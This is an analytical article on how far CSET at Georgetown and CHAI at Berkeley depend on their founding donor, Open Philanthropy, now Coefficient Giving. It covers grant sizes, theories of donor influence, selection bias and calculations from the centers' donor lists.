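# Funding dependence and independence of AI research centers started by a single philanthropist

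## The two centers and the donor who paid for their launch

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University and the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley, are two of the best-known academic centers working on AI risks and policy. CHAI opened in 2016 and does mostly technical research. CSET opened in 2019 and writes analysis for policymakers. Both started with money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and the software company Asana, and his wife, Cari Tuna. The couple give through their foundation, Good Ventures, and rely on Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, for advice on where to give.

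Many research centers begin with one large donor. These two draw more scrutiny than most because governments listen to them, and because their founding donor has firm views about AI and a financial stake in Anthropic, an AI company.

### What the centers do

CSET is part of Georgetown's Walsh School of Foreign Service. Its staff study what AI, advanced computing and biotechnology mean for national and international security, and present the results to officials and legislators in reports, briefings and testimony. In one project described in its 2025 annual report (CSET, 2026), researchers reviewed nearly 3,000 AI-related defense contract awards to see how China's commercial companies and military work together.

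CSET's founding director was Jason Matheny, who had previously run IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. Dewey Murdick, a member of the founding team, later held the post. Helen Toner succeeded Murdick as interim executive director on September 2, 2025, as CSET (2025) announced, and the center's staff page, CSET's *Helen Toner*, now lists her as executive director. Toner was also on the founding team, and before that she was a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy. Her earlier job ties CSET's current head to the organization that recommended its launch grant, though such moves are common in a field this small and the tie proves nothing about CSET's work.

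CSET's size is hard to establish. Toner wrote in the 2025 annual report that the center "quickly grew to be the largest research organization in the world" on AI policy, but gave no headcount. The report lists seven research teams, on subjects from cybersecurity to the AI workforce.

CHAI is more loosely organized. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the standard AI textbook, founded it and is its faculty director. It is based in the Berkeley AI Research Lab, and CHAI (2022) also listed branches at Michigan and Cornell. Its aim is to turn AI research toward "provably beneficial" systems, meaning systems that can be proven to behave well in both expected and unexpected situations, not just observed to do so in tests. Some of its researchers work on "assistance games", which involve how a machine can learn what a person wants from imperfect instructions. Others try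 to break existing systems. Russell (2023), in *Progress Report*, described how CHAI researchers beat superhuman Go programs with a silly strategy that would fool no human player, and counted 32 papers by CHAI students in the twelve months to April 2023.

CHAI's staff directory, *Our People*, lists ten faculty members at Berkeley, Cornell, Michigan and Princeton, six researchers, seven research fellows and three administrative staff, including the executive director, Mark Nitzberg. These numbers are rough because the directory appears to be out of date; one professor's entry still announces a move to Princeton in July 2018. Most of CHAI's senior people are professors, who would keep their university posts if the center closed, whereas a CSET analyst's job depends on CSET continuing to exist.

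### The launch grants

Open Philanthropy recommended $5,555,550 over five years to launch CHAI. Russell estimated at the time that a fully funded center would spend between $1.5 million and $2 million in its first year and later about $7 million a year. Spread evenly, the grant came to about $1.1 million a year, or between 56 and 74 percent of the estimated first-year spending and about 16 percent of the later annual spending.

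Russell already had some smaller research grants, but most of that money was committed, and Open Philanthropy's staff understood that he would not announce a new center without substantial new funding. They knew of no other funder likely to provide it soon. CHAI would probably not have started in 2016 without this grant, but the grant was too small to build the center Russell had in mind. The staff also forecast a 50 percent chance that in two years CHAI would be spending at least $2 million a year and would have a reasonably good reputation with at least one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisors. The launch grant, spread evenly over its term, could not have paid for that level of spending.

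The January 2019 grant that launched CSET was $55 million over five years, according to Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*. That is $11 million a year, about ten times CHAI's rate. Open Philanthropy's staff called the grant large compared with their other individual grants to date. In its announcement, *Largest U.S. Center on Artificial Intelligence Policy Comes to Georgetown*, Georgetown presented Open Philanthropy as the funder and mentioned no other.

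The two centers also came to their universities in different ways. CHAI formed around a professor whom Berkeley already employed. Georgetown beat several other leading universities to host CSET, which came with a director and a donor. A university that competes for a center presumably has less leverage in any later dispute with the center's funder, although nobody has reported such a dispute at Georgetown.

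Staff at both universities reviewed Open Philanthropy's descriptions of these grants before publication. Because both parties were content to make the descriptions public, they are good evidence for the sums and the stated reasons but poor evidence about any disagreement behind them.

### The route of a grant

Universities and centers usually name Open Philanthropy as the giver. CHAI wrote in its two-sentence launch notice, *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI* (2016), that the Open Philanthropy Project had "awarded" the grant. Open Philanthropy wrote that it had "recommended" the grant, which is legally different. The money passes through several parties, and who has the power to stop it changes along the way.

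1. Moskovitz and Tuna put money into Good Ventures. From then on US tax law bars them from taking it back for private use, but the foundation still chooses which charities receive it. Some grants come instead from donor-advised funds, which are accounts at a sponsoring charity. There the sponsor legally owns the money and the donors only advise, though sponsors seldom refuse.

2. Staff at Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, investigate a possible grant and recommend it. They cannot pay it themselves. As Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure* sets out, most of the staff work for two legal entities that make no grants, and the payments come from others, Good Ventures among them. A recommendation that the paying entity declines goes nowhere.

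3. The university receives the grant. Georgetown and Berkeley were the named recipients, since each center is part of its university. The university can refuse the money, and it can reorganize or close the center. What it cannot do on its own authority is move a restricted gift to some unrelated purpose. Under American charity law that generally takes the donor's consent or a court's.

4. The center spends the money. Its director or its professors decide on hiring and projects within the purpose of the grant and the university's rules.

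The adviser and the payer are formally separate, but the same two people have leading roles in both. Tuna chairs the adviser's four-member board, and Moskovitz, Elie Hassenfeld and the chief executive, Alexander Berger, hold the other seats. According to Open Philanthropy's *Governance*, a page that predates the change of name, the couple accounted for most of its grantmaking and covered its operating costs, while Good Ventures had no employees and relied on Open Philanthropy's research. The adviser thus depended on the couple at least as heavily as the centers did.

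Moskovitz and Tuna may not choose AI grants themselves. In the Stanford PACS interview *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, Tuna recalled being drawn mainly to global health for years and not fully sharing colleagues' sense of urgency about AI safety. Tuna credited the AI work to people whose judgment the couple trusted and whom they left free to act. If that is right, the opinions of a few program staff mattered most to CSET and CHAI at their launch, and the donors held a veto they had little inclination to use.

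If a five-year grant is paid in installments, the funder may be able to withhold later ones, depending on the agreement. Open Philanthropy's description of the CSET grant gives no payment schedule and no terms for ending it early. However, the staff wrote that if Matheny left, they "would need to reconsider our support for, and alignment with, the future plans". That could refer to the remaining years of the grant or only to a renewal. Matheny did leave, and with Murdick as director CSET announced an enlarged agreement with its "main funder". This continued support counts against the idea that Open Philanthropy would drop CSET over any change it had not chosen, though the change of director was a mild test because Murdick came from the team that Open Philanthropy had already praised.

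The organization between the donor and the centers has changed too. It began as a partnership between Good Ventures and the charity evaluator GiveWell and became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017), after the CHAI grant. It took its present name, Coefficient Giving, on November 18, 2025. Coefficient Giving (2025) described the change as part of a push to serve more donors, and reported directing over $100 million from donors other than Good Ventures in 2024 and more than twice that in 2025. The wider donor base does not affect the launch grants, but a recommendation from Coefficient Giving for a new grant no longer implies that Moskovitz and Tuna are paying.

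### Who pays, who picks the topics, who decides the conclusions

Knowing who paid for research doesn't establish who chose the topic or wrote the conclusions, though people arguing about these centers often assume that the funder shaped the conclusions. A donor can pay for all of a center's work without ever reading a draft, and a company that pays for only one small study can insist on approving it before release.

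The founding funder, through Open Philanthropy, chose AI safety as CHAI's field and the intersection of security and emerging technology, starting with AI, as CSET's. Within those fields, the centers have had more freedom to choose topics. Open Philanthropy listed subjects that CHAI "may focus on", such as how a machine could infer human values from text and video, and the wording leaves the choice with the researchers. CSET's agenda, according to CSET's *Funding Policy*, comes from the questions of policymakers and other leaders and from gaps that its own staff notice. This account, which is CSET's own, does not list funders as a source of the agenda.

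The same policy commits CSET to independent analysis and to accepting money only from parties who respect that independence, but it doesn't show whether CSET has kept these commitments. Comparing CSET's publications since 2019 with the opinions Open Philanthropy described when it made the grant is more useful. Open Philanthropy's staff thought that national security circles cared too much about technological superiority and too little about accidents and arms races. They also feared that heavy regulation of AI could come too early and do harm, and they believed that CSET shared their caution. Agreement between the publications and these opinions would not show pressure, though, because Open Philanthropy picked a team whose outlook it already liked.

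The launch grants were closer to general support, which a center may spend as it chooses on salaries, rent or unplanned studies, than to project grants, which pay for a named piece of work. They specified a field but left the individual studies open. General support gives a center more day-to-day freedom than a project grant, which gives the funder more say over a particular topic. But when general support makes up most of the budget, losing it would threaten every job at once.

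"Funding dependence" here refers to that last danger, the degree to which a center would have to shrink or close if one funder left. A center reduces it by diversifying, which means lowering the largest funder's share of its income. Adding donors is not enough, since a center with forty donors still depends on one of them if that donor pays 80 percent of its bills.

A conflict of interest exists when a person's or an institution's other interests could bias its judgment, whether or not they do. An analyst who owns shares in a chip maker and writes about export controls on chips has one, even if the analysis is correct. The usual remedies are disclosure and recusal, which means stepping aside from the project. Recusal works for an individual, but it is hard to see how a whole center could recuse itself from its main funder, so institutional conflicts are harder to handle. They are most acute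 with the frontier labs, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that build the most capable models, because both centers work on questions in which those companies have a financial stake.

Nobody can observe whether CSET or CHAI would have studied other topics, reached other conclusions or spoken more bluntly with a different donor, so all the evidence is indirect. Grant records and donor lists can show how large the founding funder's share is. Disclosure policies and staff biographies can show which conflicts of interest exist and whether outsiders could find them. Researchers can compare publications and public statements with the funder's interests, but like-minded people can agree without any pressure. Grantees and critics can describe self-censorship, which means avoiding a topic or softening a conclusion that a funder might dislike. Self-censorship leaves few documents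 behind. Researchers in other fields, especially medicine, have measured whether studies tend to favor whoever paid for them, a tendency known as the sponsorship effect.

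## How one donor could influence a center, and what could prevent it

A funder who never reads a draft can still have power over a research center, if the center needs the money more than the funder needs the center. Organizational scholars study such unequal relationships using resource dependence theory. Its originators were thinking mainly of companies, but it fits a center with one main donor fairly well.

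### Resource dependence

Resource dependence theory builds on a 1962 article in which the sociologist Richard Emerson argued that power belongs to relationships and not to people. Jaquette's lecture notes, *Resource Dependence Theory Part I, Emerson’s Theory of Power*, give the example of a professor who wants research money from a foundation. The professor depends more on the foundation the more they want the money and the harder it is to get elsewhere. The foundation's power over the professor equals that dependence.

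Pfeffer and Salancik (1978), in *The External Control of Organizations*, applied the idea to whole organizations. They argued that an outsider has more control over an organization when the outsider's resource is more vital, when the outsider has more discretion over who gets it and how they use it, and when there are fewer substitutes. Every office needs electricity, for example, but a power company has little control over its customers because it can't simply refuse to serve them.

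How vital a resource is depends partly on its share of the total and partly on whether the organization could continue without it. CSET reported having more than 50 full-time staff by August 2021, and it relies on funders outside Georgetown, so losing its main funder would mean losing salaries. At CHAI, the same loss would mainly affect students and administrators rather than the professors.

A foundation has almost complete discretion before it signs an agreement, since nothing obliges it to fund AI research. After it signs, the center decides much of how the money is used, especially if the grant is for general support. The funder's power should therefore be greatest at the launch and again when the grant comes up for renewal.

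Both centers had few alternative funders when they launched, and at CHAI this was part of the reason for the grant. Russell had applied to the National Science Foundation for roughly $7 million to $10 million over ten years, but Open Philanthropy decided not to wait for the outcome because such awards are very competitive. Open Philanthropy also favored projects without other backers as a general policy. In a 2016 essay on "hits-based giving", Holden Karnofsky, who then led Open Philanthropy, advised hesitating over any project that seemed a natural fit for another funder, because money achieves less when someone else would have funded the project anyway. The advice is sensible, but a funder who follows it will tend to have grantees who can't easily replace its money.

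*Resource Dependence Theory* (Davis and Cobb, 2009) points out that dependence can run in both directions. Open Philanthropy's staff called the CSET grant the best chance they expected for some time to fill an important gap. A funder with only one good candidate depends on that candidate, so Matheny was presumably in a strong position in the months before the launch. Open Philanthropy probably had the stronger position afterward, when CSET had a payroll to meet and the funder could look for other think tanks to support.

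Pfeffer and Salancik add a qualification that supports defenders of single donors. They hold that relying on a vital resource causes an organization no trouble as long as the supply is stable and ample, but makes it vulnerable when the supply might change. If so, a center that gets 90 percent of its money from one secure source may be less vulnerable than one with ten donors who might all leave next year.

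The evidence for the theory comes from studies of companies. Davis and Cobb note that the early studies correlated mergers and shared board members across whole industries, which may reveal little about any single firm, and that by the 1990s companies had largely given up some of the behavior studied. None of this work tested whether a donor's power changes what researchers write. The theory helps identify where a funder has power, but not whether the funder uses it.

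### Channels of influence

The crudest use of such power would be to demand a different conclusion. For *No such thing as a free donation?*, a study of nuclear weapons policy, Kjølv Egeland and Benoît Pelopidas examined the funding of 45 leading think tanks and interviewed nine analysts and four grant managers. They report that funding had real effects on intellectual freedom, but that direct censorship was fairly rare. Self-censorship was more common, and nearly all the analysts admitted to it. These rates can't be applied to AI research, because the 13 interviewees were not a representative sample and the funders were mostly governments and arms makers. But fear of losing funding may lead AI researchers to censor themselves too. A former grant manager for a foreign ministry told Egeland and Pelopidas that the ministry's main deterrent was its ability to deny future funding, which works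 without anyone mentioning it.

The prospect of renewal is important to a center long before a grant runs out. CSET's launch grant had a five-year term, but Open Philanthropy decided to fund the center three times, in January 2019, January 2021 and August 2021. Staff who hope for an early top-up therefore have reason to think about the funder's opinion throughout the term, not only in its last year.

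Funders can also exert influence earlier, by choosing the founder. Open Philanthropy's staff considered Russell more focused on the risks they cared about most than any comparably senior mainstream academic they knew of. It was reasonable to look for that focus, since a center on AI safety needs a director who believes in the subject. But it also made it likely that Russell and Open Philanthropy would agree on a great deal even before the grant.

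Hiring through a shared network can extend that agreement to the staff. Karnofsky wrote that Open Philanthropy looked for program officers with strong connections in their fields, and that these officers were sometimes friends with the people best placed to be advisers or grantees. He accepted some risk of an intellectual "bubble", and thought that avoiding such ties altogether would mean passing over some of the best grants. Networks also affect who has influence inside a center. In resource dependence theory, insiders who bring in a scarce resource gain more say in decisions. At a center with one main donor, those insiders are the few people the donor's advisers know and trust.

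However, the shared network explains little of CSET's first team. Open Philanthropy listed seven founding members besides Matheny, and only Toner had worked at the foundation. The others came from places such as the CIA, the Department of Homeland Security, Harvard and the research firm Gartner. The team seems to have come more from Matheny's contacts as a former intelligence official than from the foundation's.

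### Agreement without pressure

Selection deserves more attention than the other channels because it can bias a whole field even if every researcher in it is honest. *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) illustrates this with a medical disaster. In the late 1970s, cardiologists disagreed about drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats. A cautious group around Bernard Lown at Harvard judged the drugs by whether patients survived, which took years to establish. Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle judged them by whether the heartbeat became regular, which took days or weeks and made the drugs look good.

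Drug companies funded researchers who used the quicker measure. Those researchers published a lot, wrote textbooks and sat on government advisory panels, until even cardiologists with no industry money used their method. Then a large randomized trial showed that the drugs sharply increased the risk of death. By one estimate, the drugs had killed tens of thousands of people or more. Yet Morganroth held the same opinions before and after he took industry money, and the companies had raised the standing of people who already agreed with them.

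A skeptic might suspect unconscious bias, so Holman and Bruner also built a simulation in which funding cannot affect anyone's beliefs directly. Twenty researchers choose between two treatments. Giving no drug succeeds 50 percent of the time and giving the drug succeeds 45 percent of the time, but the researchers' methods differ, and some methods make the drug look better than it is. A company funds anyone whose method puts the drug's success rate above 48 percent. The money pays for extra trials, and these matter in two ways:

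- Colleagues see more of the funded researcher's results and update their beliefs accordingly.
- When someone leaves the field, a newcomer copies an existing researcher's method, and the chance of copying any one person equals that person's share of all the trials being run.

Even modest funding made the group noticeably less likely to settle on the better treatment, and larger sums reduced the likelihood further. Funding had no such effect if everyone began with the same method, because the company then had nobody to select. Adding a public agency that rewarded productivity also made the problem worse, since the company had already made its favorites productive.

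In Holman and Bruner's model, the company knows from the start how each researcher's method will perform. *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias* (Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto, 2023) instead has the company learn from experience whom to fund. The company can still push the researchers toward the wrong answer, but a second funder who gives out money at random largely counteracts the effect.

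The analogy with AI policy is imperfect. Open Philanthropy had no drug to sell, and its views on AI risk may be correct, in which case selection would help the field reach the truth sooner. But selection would favor those views even if they were wrong, and AI policy has no equivalent of a randomized trial to expose a mistake. Views also spread by similar means in both fields. By August 2021 CSET had published more than 120 reports, and former staff were working at the National Security Council, in Congress and at Stanford. Successful think tanks normally have this kind of influence, and preparing people for such jobs was one of CSET's stated goals. An equally able team with a different outlook and no comparable donor would have had far less reach.

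All this makes influence hard to detect. How a funder treats a grantee who changes course is more informative than how it treats one who has agreed with it all along. Winkle changed course after finding that the drugs could have deadly side effects, and the companies canceled Winkle's contracts. If the director of an AI center came to disagree publicly with its founding funder, the funder's next grant decision would provide similar evidence.

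### The 2019 CSET grant as a worked example

Open Philanthropy's description of its launch grant to CSET shows most of these channels. The staff openly chose people partly for their opinions. They liked Matheny's government experience and standing among officials, but also believed that Matheny was unusually attentive to the risks of new technologies and broadly shared their interest in cost-effective ways of doing good. They expected the founding team to give policymakers "safety-conscious" advice.

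The funder was just as open about its fear of early regulation. It listed the risk that CSET could bring on "premature regulatory attention", though it considered CSET "well-positioned to communicate carefully". CSET's staff had reviewed the text, so they knew without being told which kind of advice their funder would regret. If CSET's early reports were restrained about regulation, the reason could be the authors' own judgment, a wish to please the funder, or both. Still, a funder that publishes such worries gives critics something to check, and many funders keep theirs private.

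The staff's remark that they would "reconsider" their support if Matheny left comes closest to a condition. They listed his departure among the risks of the grant and explained that leadership matters more than usual in a new organization. An investor in a start-up might well write the same. But they went further by saying they would also reconsider their "alignment" with CSET's plans, which suggests that they saw agreement about the center's direction as part of the basis for funding it.

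Matheny left in March 2021 for three simultaneous posts in the Biden White House, and FedScoop reported that Murdick had taken over as interim director. The August grant is evidence of how the funder reacted, unlike the $8 million grant of January 2021, which Good Ventures described while still naming Matheny as CSET's leader. Open Philanthropy recommended $38.92 million over three years for general support, or almost $13 million a year, in addition to the launch grant. CSET put the increase at $42 million.

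So the funder's support did not depend on Matheny staying. But he left for the kind of senior government job CSET hoped its people would get, and nothing suggests that Murdick's plans for CSET differed from the funder's. The episode therefore can't show what Open Philanthropy would have done if a new director had, for example, campaigned for strict licensing of AI models while the funder's staff still thought heavy regulation was premature.

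### Safeguards

Long-term general support is closest to the stable and ample supply that Pfeffer and Salancik had in mind. On Think Tanks' *The price of independence* (2025) credits such core funding with giving researchers stability and freedom. One analyst in Egeland and Pelopidas's study, whose think tank had close ties to its main funder, was somewhat reassured that the funder could not easily withdraw the money. This protection weakens as a grant nears its end, and it does little for a center that hires up to the limit of its budget and has no reserve to carry it through a refusal.

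A university can limit a donor's influence over researchers, since university gift policies commonly leave appointments and publication to the university. But the administrators who apply these policies usually also want the donor's next gift, and such rules have failed before. In 2018, George Mason University acknowledged that some past agreements had given donors, including the Charles Koch Foundation, a role in selecting and evaluating professors. Even a strictly enforced policy would not stop a donor from picking a founder and then looking for a university to host the center, which is roughly how CSET came to Georgetown.

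Tenure is stronger protection for the people who have it. Russell could publish an attack on the founding funder and remain a professor at Berkeley. When CHAI opened, Russell also had money from other sources, including about $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust, a British foundation. Most think-tank analysts have less protection, as do doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers, whose pay often comes from grants.

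Both centers and their funder also have reputations to protect. CSET is useful to Open Philanthropy only if officials of both parties trust it, and a single leaked email asking for a softer conclusion could ruin that trust. This is a good reason to doubt that the funder interferes so directly. Concern for reputation is a weaker safeguard against self-censorship, because readers can criticize a slanted report but will seldom notice that a report was never written.

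Some think tanks cap the share of their funding that can come from any one donor. Grupo FARO, in Ecuador, sets its cap at 30 percent, according to On Think Tanks. A center that starts with a single large gift can't meet such a cap at first, but it could promise to meet one by a certain year so that outsiders could judge its progress.

### Three views of the single donor

Murdick made the case for a patient donor in 2021, saying that CSET's funding let researchers pursue the most important topics "without being wedded to short-term project deliverables". *The Costs of Competition in Distributing Scarce Research Funds* (2024) includes the time researchers spend writing and reviewing proposals among the drawbacks of competing for grants, and warns that competitive funding can make viewpoints more alike through favoritism or conservatism. A lone donor can back work that committees avoid. Karnofsky's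 example was Katharine McCormick, whom the writer Jonathan Eig credits as the sole funder of crucial early research on the contraceptive pill, when the subject was too controversial for governments and most foundations. On this view, CHAI would realistically not have started in 2016 without one main donor. The argument is persuasive for launching a center, but less so for staying with one donor ten years later, when the center has a record to show other funders.

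Other people worry more about the field than about any one center. If the same donor funds many of the groups working on a question, the field can end up with that donor's blind spots, even if the donor means well and never interferes. *Past performance, peer review, and project selection* (2009), a study of grant decisions in the social and behavioral sciences, concludes that funders can hardly pick the best individual researchers, and recommends a variety of funding institutions instead. Open Philanthropy, by contrast, tended to concentrate decisions in a few people. Karnofsky wanted as few people as possible to set strategy, ideally just the staff member who knew a cause best, and Luke Muehlhauser investigated both the 2019 and August 2021 grants to CSET.

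The 2019 grant shows, in a small way, how a funder can find outside support for its views in work it helped to promote. Open Philanthropy's staff cited *Technology Roulette*, a report by the former Navy secretary Richard Danzig, to support their belief that national security officials cared too much about technological superiority. They disclosed in a footnote that Open Philanthropy had funded outreach about the report. Danzig may well be right, but when a field's main funder helps to promote arguments that it later cites, the field needs other funders who would promote the replies.

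The remaining view is that many donors with something to sell are worse than one donor with nothing to sell. The usual funders of foreign policy research are hardly neutral. On Think Tanks cites a database from the Quincy Institute, itself a think tank, showing that the leading US foreign policy think tanks received about $1.5 billion from the US government, $110 million from foreign governments and $35 million from Pentagon contractors. More than a third of them disclosed nothing about their donors. Pelopidas argues that a long donor list can hide a conflict of interest, because a company that profits from a think tank's work can point to the other donors.

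Having several donors protects a center's conclusions only if those donors want different things. If ten AI companies each paid a tenth of a center's budget, none could close it alone, but all ten might oppose the same licensing law, and the center would know it. Even having donors with conflicting interests may not make the work bolder. One of Egeland and Pelopidas's interviewees said that serving such donors led to banal consensus statements, although another found that having several donors increased intellectual freedom.

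This defense of the single donor is strongest when the donor has no commercial interest in the subject. Moskovitz and Tuna only partly meet that condition because they have a stake in Anthropic.

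## Grant records and donor lists: how far CSET and CHAI have diversified

A founding funder's share of a center's income can fall because other donors give more or because the founding funder gives less. Dependence falls either way, but the center may also have to shrink if the founding funder gives less. Telling which happened requires knowing how much each donor gave. Foundations publish exact sums for individual grants. CSET lists its donors in bands, such as $200,000 to $499,999, which narrow each donor's share to a range.

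### The founding funder's grants to CSET

CSET has received at least four grants from its founding funder. The launch grant was $55 million. Two general support grants followed in 2021, one of $8 million in January and one of, according to Open Philanthropy, $38.92 million in August. These three grants total $101.92 million.

The fourth grant is easy to overlook because it came from a different Open Philanthropy program, biosecurity. Open Philanthropy recommended $3.33 million over three years for a study of dual-use biology, meaning research that could help someone cause harm as well as prevent it. The grant gave CSET a second program officer to satisfy but did not add a donor. It brings the total to $105.25 million.

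CSET put the 2021 increase about $3 million higher than the August grant, probably because it also counted the biosecurity grant. The two grants total $42.25 million.

CSET expected its founding funder's money to cover 2019 through 2025, an average of about $15 million a year. Spending can't have been that even, because CSET grew from 2 people to more than 60 in its first five years (CSET, 2023). It must have spent much less than $15 million a year at first, and then either spent more later or kept some in reserve. CSET's annual reports for 2023, 2024 and 2025 contain no budget, so the average is a rough guide to how much a replacement donor would have to give each year.

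The launch grant and the August 2021 grant also overlapped. From August 2021 to January 2024, they were together worth about $24 million a year on paper. A center with 50 or 60 staff would have had trouble spending that much, which is another reason to think some of the money lasted beyond the grants' terms.

### A worked example from the 2023 donor list

In its annual report for 2023, CSET thanked 13 donors. Open Philanthropy was the only one in the top band, for gifts of $100 million or more. The other 12 were in five lower bands. Adding up the minimum of each donor's band gives the least those 12 could have given in total, and adding up the maximums gives the most.

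| Band | Donors other than the founding funder | Lowest total | Highest total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000,000–$6,000,000 | Musk Foundation, NobleReach Foundation, William & Flora Hewlett Foundation | $3,000,000 | $18,000,000 |
| $500,000–$999,999 | Diller – von Furstenberg Foundation, Patrick J. McGovern Foundation | $1,000,000 | $1,999,998 |
| $200,000–$499,999 | Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, Effective Giving, Rob Granieri Fund, Rockefeller Foundation | $800,000 | $1,999,996 |
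| $15,000–$199,999 | Chao Family, one anonymous donor | $30,000 | $399,998 |
| $2,500–$14,999 | Timothy McDonald | $2,500 | $14,999 |
| **All 12** | | **$4,832,500** | **$22,414,991** |

The founding funder's share of the total is 82 percent if the other donors gave as much as their bands allow (105.25 / (105.25 + 22.41)), and 96 percent if they gave as little as possible (105.25 / (105.25 + 4.83)). Without the biosecurity grant, the range is 82 to 95 percent.

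Some of the other donors publish their grants, which narrows the range. The Hewlett Foundation's *Georgetown University*, a grant page from November 2019, records a grant of $2 million over two years for CyberAI, CSET's program on AI and cybersecurity. In March 2022 Hewlett added $3 million over three years for the program. It had therefore committed $5 million by 2023, near the top of its band. The Rockefeller Foundation's *Georgetown University* records a $250,000 grant that began in November 2023. With these two donors counted at their published amounts, the other 12 gave between $8.9 million and $21.2 million, and the founding funder's share was between 83 and 92 percent.

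These figures are running totals of all gifts since 2019, not CSET's income in 2023, so they change slowly. If the founding funder had stopped giving at the end of 2023 and other donors had replaced it entirely, giving $15 million a year, its share of the total would still have been above half five years later. The total is a good measure of who paid to build CSET, but it doesn't reliably show whether a donor could now close the center by withdrawing.

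The list may also omit a few supporters. In 2021 Murdick thanked Georgetown itself and the Public Interest Technology University Network, a grantmaking alliance of universities, but neither is among the 13 donors. Georgetown presumably contributes office space and administration more than cash, and the network's money may have arrived under another donor's name. Neither is likely to change the result much. The founding funder's share would fall below 80 percent only if the other donors had given more than $26 million in total, which is more than even the most generous reading of their bands allows.

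### New donors in 2024 and 2025

Murdick wrote in the 2023 report that CSET would be "diversifying our funding and research" in 2024. The timing made sense because the launch grant's five-year term ended in January 2024 and the three-year grant of August 2021 was due to end that summer.

CSET's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) again listed donors since the founding and added seven new names. The largest new donor was the AI Safety Fund of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded. It gave between $200,000 and $499,999. Google Research, Microsoft, the National Science Foundation, the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative and Schmidt Sciences each gave between $15,000 and $199,999, and the software company Domino Data Lab gave less than $15,000. Together, the seven gave between about $280,000 and $1.5 million. The higher figure is only a tenth of the founding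 funder's yearly average. Existing donors may also have given more. The McGovern Foundation did, since its total passed $1 million that year.

Meanwhile, the Hewlett Foundation, the steadiest alternative funder, was cutting back. Its two CyberAI grants were each worth $1 million a year, but its next grant, made in October 2024 for CSET as a whole, was $275,000 for 12 months. The 2022 grant still had some months to run, which delayed the full reduction, but by the spring of 2025 Hewlett's yearly funding had fallen by nearly three-quarters.

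The donor list in CSET's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) covers only gifts made during 2025 and does not include Open Philanthropy. Craig Falls, an individual donor, and Google.org, Google's philanthropic arm, each gave at least $1 million. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, and the NobleReach, Smith Richardson and Hewlett foundations each gave between $100,000 and $999,999. Apple and two defense suppliers, Leidos and Forterra, each gave between $15,000 and $99,999. Four donors gave less than $15,000, including the chip maker Nvidia and Richard Danzig, whose report Open Philanthropy had cited when it launched CSET.

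The lower limits of these bands add up to $2.45 million, but CSET announced Google.org's award as $2 million. Counting all of that award in 2025 raises the minimum to about $3.4 million.

The maximum is harder to find because the top band for 2025 has no upper limit, but CSET's running list of all its donors provides one. In September 2026, CSET still listed Falls's total giving as between $1 million and $9,999,999, and the Smith Richardson Foundation's as below $500,000. With those limits, and every other donor except Google.org counted at the top of its band, the 2025 gifts come to at most $15.9 million.

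CSET may have replaced the founding funder's $15 million a year, but only if Falls gave at least $9.1 million, or roughly 60 percent of the year's gifts. CSET would then have exchanged one dominant donor for another. If Falls gave less than half of the total, the total was below $11.8 million, more than a fifth short of the founding funder's average. If Falls gave only $1 million, the total was at most $6.9 million. In none of these cases would a broad group of donors have fully replaced the founding funder's money.

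These sums include only new gifts, so they don't show how much CSET had to spend. A donor who made a three-year grant in 2023 might not appear on the 2025 list even if CSET was still spending the money. The founding funder's own grants were meant to last into 2025, and the Google.org award may pay for more than one year of work.

Open Philanthropy's absence from the 2025 list suggests that it made no new gift that year. It could have made a grant in 2024 without changing the running list, which already placed it in the open-ended top band. It could also have made one in 2026. That September, ten months after Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving, the running list still used the old name. CSET would probably have updated the name if it had received a new grant since the change, but this is weak evidence because websites are often out of date.

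CSET's donor list grew from 13 names in 2023 to 20 in 2024 and 30 by September 2026, but the founding funder has still provided most of the center's money. Even if it gave nothing after its four known grants, it provided between 66 and 89 percent of all the money CSET has received. The low end is probably too low, because it assumes that Falls and the Musk, NobleReach and McGovern foundations each gave almost $10 million.

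### Signs of a smaller center

Judging by staff numbers, CSET's new donors do not seem to have fully replaced the old one's funding. CSET had 63 full-time staff in 2023. In July 2026, its *Our Team* page listed 56 people, including seven non-resident fellows or outside affiliates. Without those seven, CSET had 49 people, about a fifth fewer than its full-time staff in 2023.

The comparison is rough because the web page doesn't separate full-time from part-time staff. If some of the 49 work part-time, the fall was larger. Some of the fall in staff may be ordinary turnover, since CSET was still hiring in September 2026, when it advertised for someone to lead its research on national security uses of AI. Output also fell, from more than 100 analyses in 2023 to just over 80 in 2024, but that could have other causes, such as a decision to write longer reports.

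A cut in income also need not lead to an equal cut in jobs, because CSET could shrink its Foundational Research Grants program, which pays outside researchers for technical work on AI, before dismissing its own analysts. In 2024 one grantee, the nonprofit OpenMined, helped Anthropic and the UK government carry out a joint testing exercise.

Most likely, CSET's income fell as the founding funder's grants ran out, other donors replaced part of the lost money, and CSET shrank without a sudden collapse. Savings may have offset some of the loss. CSET's yearly spending and reserves would show whether this is right.

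### Commercial donors

CSET's 2023 donor list included no technology company under its own name. By September 2026 the running list included Apple, Google Research, Leidos, Microsoft, Scale AI, Domino Data Lab, Forterra and Nvidia, as well as Google.org and the Frontier Model Forum's fund. Scale AI, which prepares data for training AI models, appears on neither the 2024 running list nor the list of gifts made in 2025, so it probably first gave in 2026.

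Several of these companies have a direct interest in CSET's subjects. CSET wrote that its work had helped officials in more than one administration think about how to limit China's access to chipmaking equipment, and that its 2025 report on Chinese military purchasing had informed congressional oversight of advanced chip exports. Nvidia, which designs such chips, wants to sell them widely. Leidos and Forterra sell to the US military, which CSET advises on adopting AI. *Which Ties Will Bind?*, published in 2024 by CSET's Sam Bresnick, examined how American technology companies' business in China could affect their decisions in a conflict. Apple, which has most of its products assembled in Asia and sells many of them in China, gave to CSET in 2025.

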